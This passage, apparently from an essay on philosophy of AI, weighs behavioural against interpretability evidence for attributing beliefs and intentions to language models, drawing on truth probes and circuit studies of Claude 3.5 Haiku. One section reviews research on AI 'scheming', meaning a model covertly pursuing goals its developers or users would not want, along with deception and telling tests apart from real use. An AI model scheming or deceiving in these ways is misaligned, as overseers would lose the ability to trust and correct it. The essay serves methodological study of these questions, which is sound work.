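Friedman and Duede do not think inner workings should always decide the question, although these cases may suggest it, since examining the inner workings corrected a false explanation in one case and explained a failure in another. They criticise a common method of finding mental states in a model, in which researchers list what a belief does, look for an internal state that does those things, and call it a belief. Chalmers's plan to log a system's thoughts would also need some way of matching internal states to attitudes.

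Friedman and Duede take their criteria for belief from Herrmann and Levinstein (2024). To count as a belief, a state should be mostly accurate, fit with the system's other beliefs, work across different subjects and guide what the system does. Researchers often start with accuracy, training a probe to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence is true.

Friedman and Duede cite a probe that Azaria and Mitchell trained on affirmative sentences in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that it did not generalize to negated ones. The probe had therefore detected something that correlates with truth in sentences like "Paris is in France", rather than truth in general.

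Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests how this could happen. They found that models represent truth along two directions, one of which depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. To see the problem, suppose a model represents each sentence with just two numbers. The first is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The second is the same for affirmative sentences but has the opposite sign for negated ones. A probe multiplies the first number by 0.3 and the second by 0.7, adds the results, and labels the sentence true if the total is positive:

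| Sentence | First number | Second number | Total | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | True |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −1.0 | False |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | −0.4 | False |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 0.4 | True |

The probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and misclassifies both negated ones. If its training set contained no negations, the researchers would have had no warning of this failure. A probe that used only the first number would classify all four correctly.

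One probe's failure doesn't show that all probes fail. Marks and Tegmark found that larger models represent truth in a way that carries over between sets of sentences, and that changing this representation changes whether a model treats a statement as true. Friedman and Duede accept that such results resolve many of the earlier worries. But even a probe that handles negation might track what experts believe, or what seems reasonable, because in most test sentences these coincide with what is true.

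### Belief, acceptance and Plan B

Friedman and Duede's main objection would apply even to a probe that worked perfectly. People sometimes act on a claim without believing it, which the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. Suppose the user tells her assistant, "Assume the meeting is still on Tuesday and plan my week." The assistant might then have a state that represents a Tuesday meeting, fits with the rest of its plan and guides its replies. The state would pass most of the tests for belief, but the assistant may only be accepting what she told it to assume.

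The user could tell the difference by changing what is at stake, for example by asking whether she should buy a non-refundable train ticket for Thursday. If the assistant tells her to check the date first, it was probably only accepting that the meeting was on Tuesday, without believing it. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay fairly stable when the stakes change, whereas acceptance depends on what someone is trying to do. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can make this distinction, and think that researchers need to watch what a system does in many situations.

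They find a similar problem with intentions. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Before the model began that line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and changing such features could change how the line ended. This looks like planning, but in a study of similar results, Williams argued that options the model doesn't choose still influence what it writes, which doesn't fit the commitment involved in human intentions.

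Friedman and Duede reply that people also make backup plans. Someone who intends to catch a train may choose a route that passes the bus station in case the train is cancelled. The backup plan affects her route, but she still intends to take the train. So whether the finding counts against intention depends on how single-minded we think intentions are. This supports Friedman and Duede's claim that a circuit alone doesn't show which mental term applies to it. It also shows a limit of their own approach, because the model's behaviour doesn't show this either. We couldn't learn how single-minded an intention has to be by studying more of the model's poems.

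### Behaviour first, or inner workings first?

Friedman and Duede want researchers to start from behaviour. They borrow the idea from a 2017 neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues. Weakly electric fish alter their electrical signals when they meet, so that they don't jam each other. Researchers had mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They didn't realise that prey produces much narrower signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied signals like these, they found a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

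Friedman and Duede recommend varying a language model's prompts, available tools, conversation length, and training or standing instructions. They also want "severe" tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability. By this standard, predicting more orbits was not a severe test of whether Vafa and colleagues' network had learned Newton's law, since a network that only fitted ellipses would also pass, but predicting forces came much closer.

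One of their examples is a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models, for example, for their opinion on banning single-use plastics and observed whether they chose disposable or reusable cutlery. The models then debated the question or read about it, and the researchers repeated the test. Both the stated opinions and the choices shifted significantly. This is useful to know before relying on a model in long conversations, whether or not the opinions were beliefs.

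Friedman and Duede acknowledge that the approach has a drawback. Success in one kind of situation doesn't guarantee success in another, so each new use may need new tests. They see this extra testing as appropriate caution. But the need for it also gives researchers a reason to study mechanisms, since knowing why a model succeeds can help them predict where it will fail.

Interpretability researchers' best reply is that they already check their findings against behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised the whole fact, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital. They found features for Texas between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They couldn't have identified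 this intermediate step from the answer "Austin" alone.

The researchers made this change in the original model, not just in the network that imitates it. They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring the results. They consider effects on the model's outputs the most important check on their method.

The researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Even in those examples, the method captured a small part of what the model was doing. Some changes to the model's features had an effect only at unusually high strength, and others had none. For example, strengthening the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to stop the model from saying which sport Michael Jordan plays.

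The reply works well for a label like "Texas", because researchers can say in advance what should happen if the label is right, but less well for "belief", because people disagree about what should happen. Friedman and Duede accept that research on mechanisms is worth pursuing and deny only that it provides most of the explanation. The two sides therefore disagree more about which kind of evidence should guide the other than about whether to use both.

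### What the ape-language experiments teach about scheming

Starting from behaviour is also risky, because people easily read too much into it. Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They use "scheming" to mean that a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers or users would not want.

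The chimpanzee Washoe, who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But a striking example can't show how often an ape produces a sensible combination by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could use language. He recorded Nim's sessions, counted the signs, and found from the videos that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" mostly repeated a few signs asking for an orange.

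Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in much of the work on scheming published up to mid-2025: it relies on anecdotes, lacks proper control conditions, leaves unclear what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that assumes the model has intentions. Many experiments gave a model conflicting instructions within a sinister story. They suggest comparing this with a harmless conflict, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, its inconsistency in the sinister story is poor evidence of a hidden goal.

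They also object to saying that models "know" when researchers are testing them just because the models can tell transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations. An image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, but that doesn't mean it knows whether its own computer is indoors.

Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence of scheming because they take the risk seriously, and they praise some of the studies for their controls. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future systems. Their criticisms apply to particular experiments, so later evidence has to be judged separately.

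Terrace corrected the mistake about Nim by studying behaviour more carefully, without looking inside Nim's brain, which supports Friedman and Duede. But Summerfield and colleagues' own standard for deception requires more than behaviour in the ordinary sense. A system deceives someone only if it gives false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. If researchers can't establish both, a false statement may just be a mistake.

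### What is the judgement for?

Whether to rely on outputs or inner workings depends partly on what someone wants to know. If the user only wants to know whether her assistant is useful, she can check how often it gets her appointments right. It doesn't matter to her whether it adds up the hours by carrying or by combining an estimate with a last digit. Looking inside would help her only if it predicted mistakes she hadn't yet seen.

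Competence in new situations is harder to judge from past success, as the orbit network shows. The most direct evidence is how a system handles tasks that differ from its training in ways that matter, such as predicting forces instead of positions. Inner workings matter more when nobody can test the new situation in advance. If researchers know that a network fits ellipses, they can expect it to struggle with planets that follow other paths, even before they have an example.

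To judge honesty, researchers have to compare what a model tells people with what it represents as true. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it did its sum, but there is no sign that it represented its real method and reported a different one, so the case isn't evidence of dishonesty. The experiments with hints also fall short, because they show that the hint mattered but not that the model had registered this. Behaviour can still provide some evidence, since a model that gives the right answer to one person and a wrong one to another who would be better off knowing the truth is less likely to be making an honest mistake. Inner evidence would be more direct, but it requires a probe that tracks what the model takes to be true, and researchers have found such probes hard to build.

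In practice, telling whether an assistant believes something takes both behavioural and internal evidence, whichever criterion someone adopts. Probes and edits can show that the assistant has a state representing that a meeting is on Tuesday, and that this state affects its replies. Changing the stakes and the evidence it is given can then help show whether it believes this or merely accepts it. The two criteria differ only over whether the inner facts also help make the ascription true.

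A system has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that people could wrong it by how they treat it. Usefulness is almost no evidence of this, since a pocket calculator is useful. What a model writes about its own feelings is weak evidence too, as Shevlin pointed out. If moral status depends on having experiences, inner workings may be a better guide, but researchers don't agree on which processes give rise to experience. Friedman and Duede want behavioural research to help answer questions including what we owe to language models. However, their worked examples are about when to trust a model and how its opinions change, and neither shows how to test behaviourally whether anything matters to the model.
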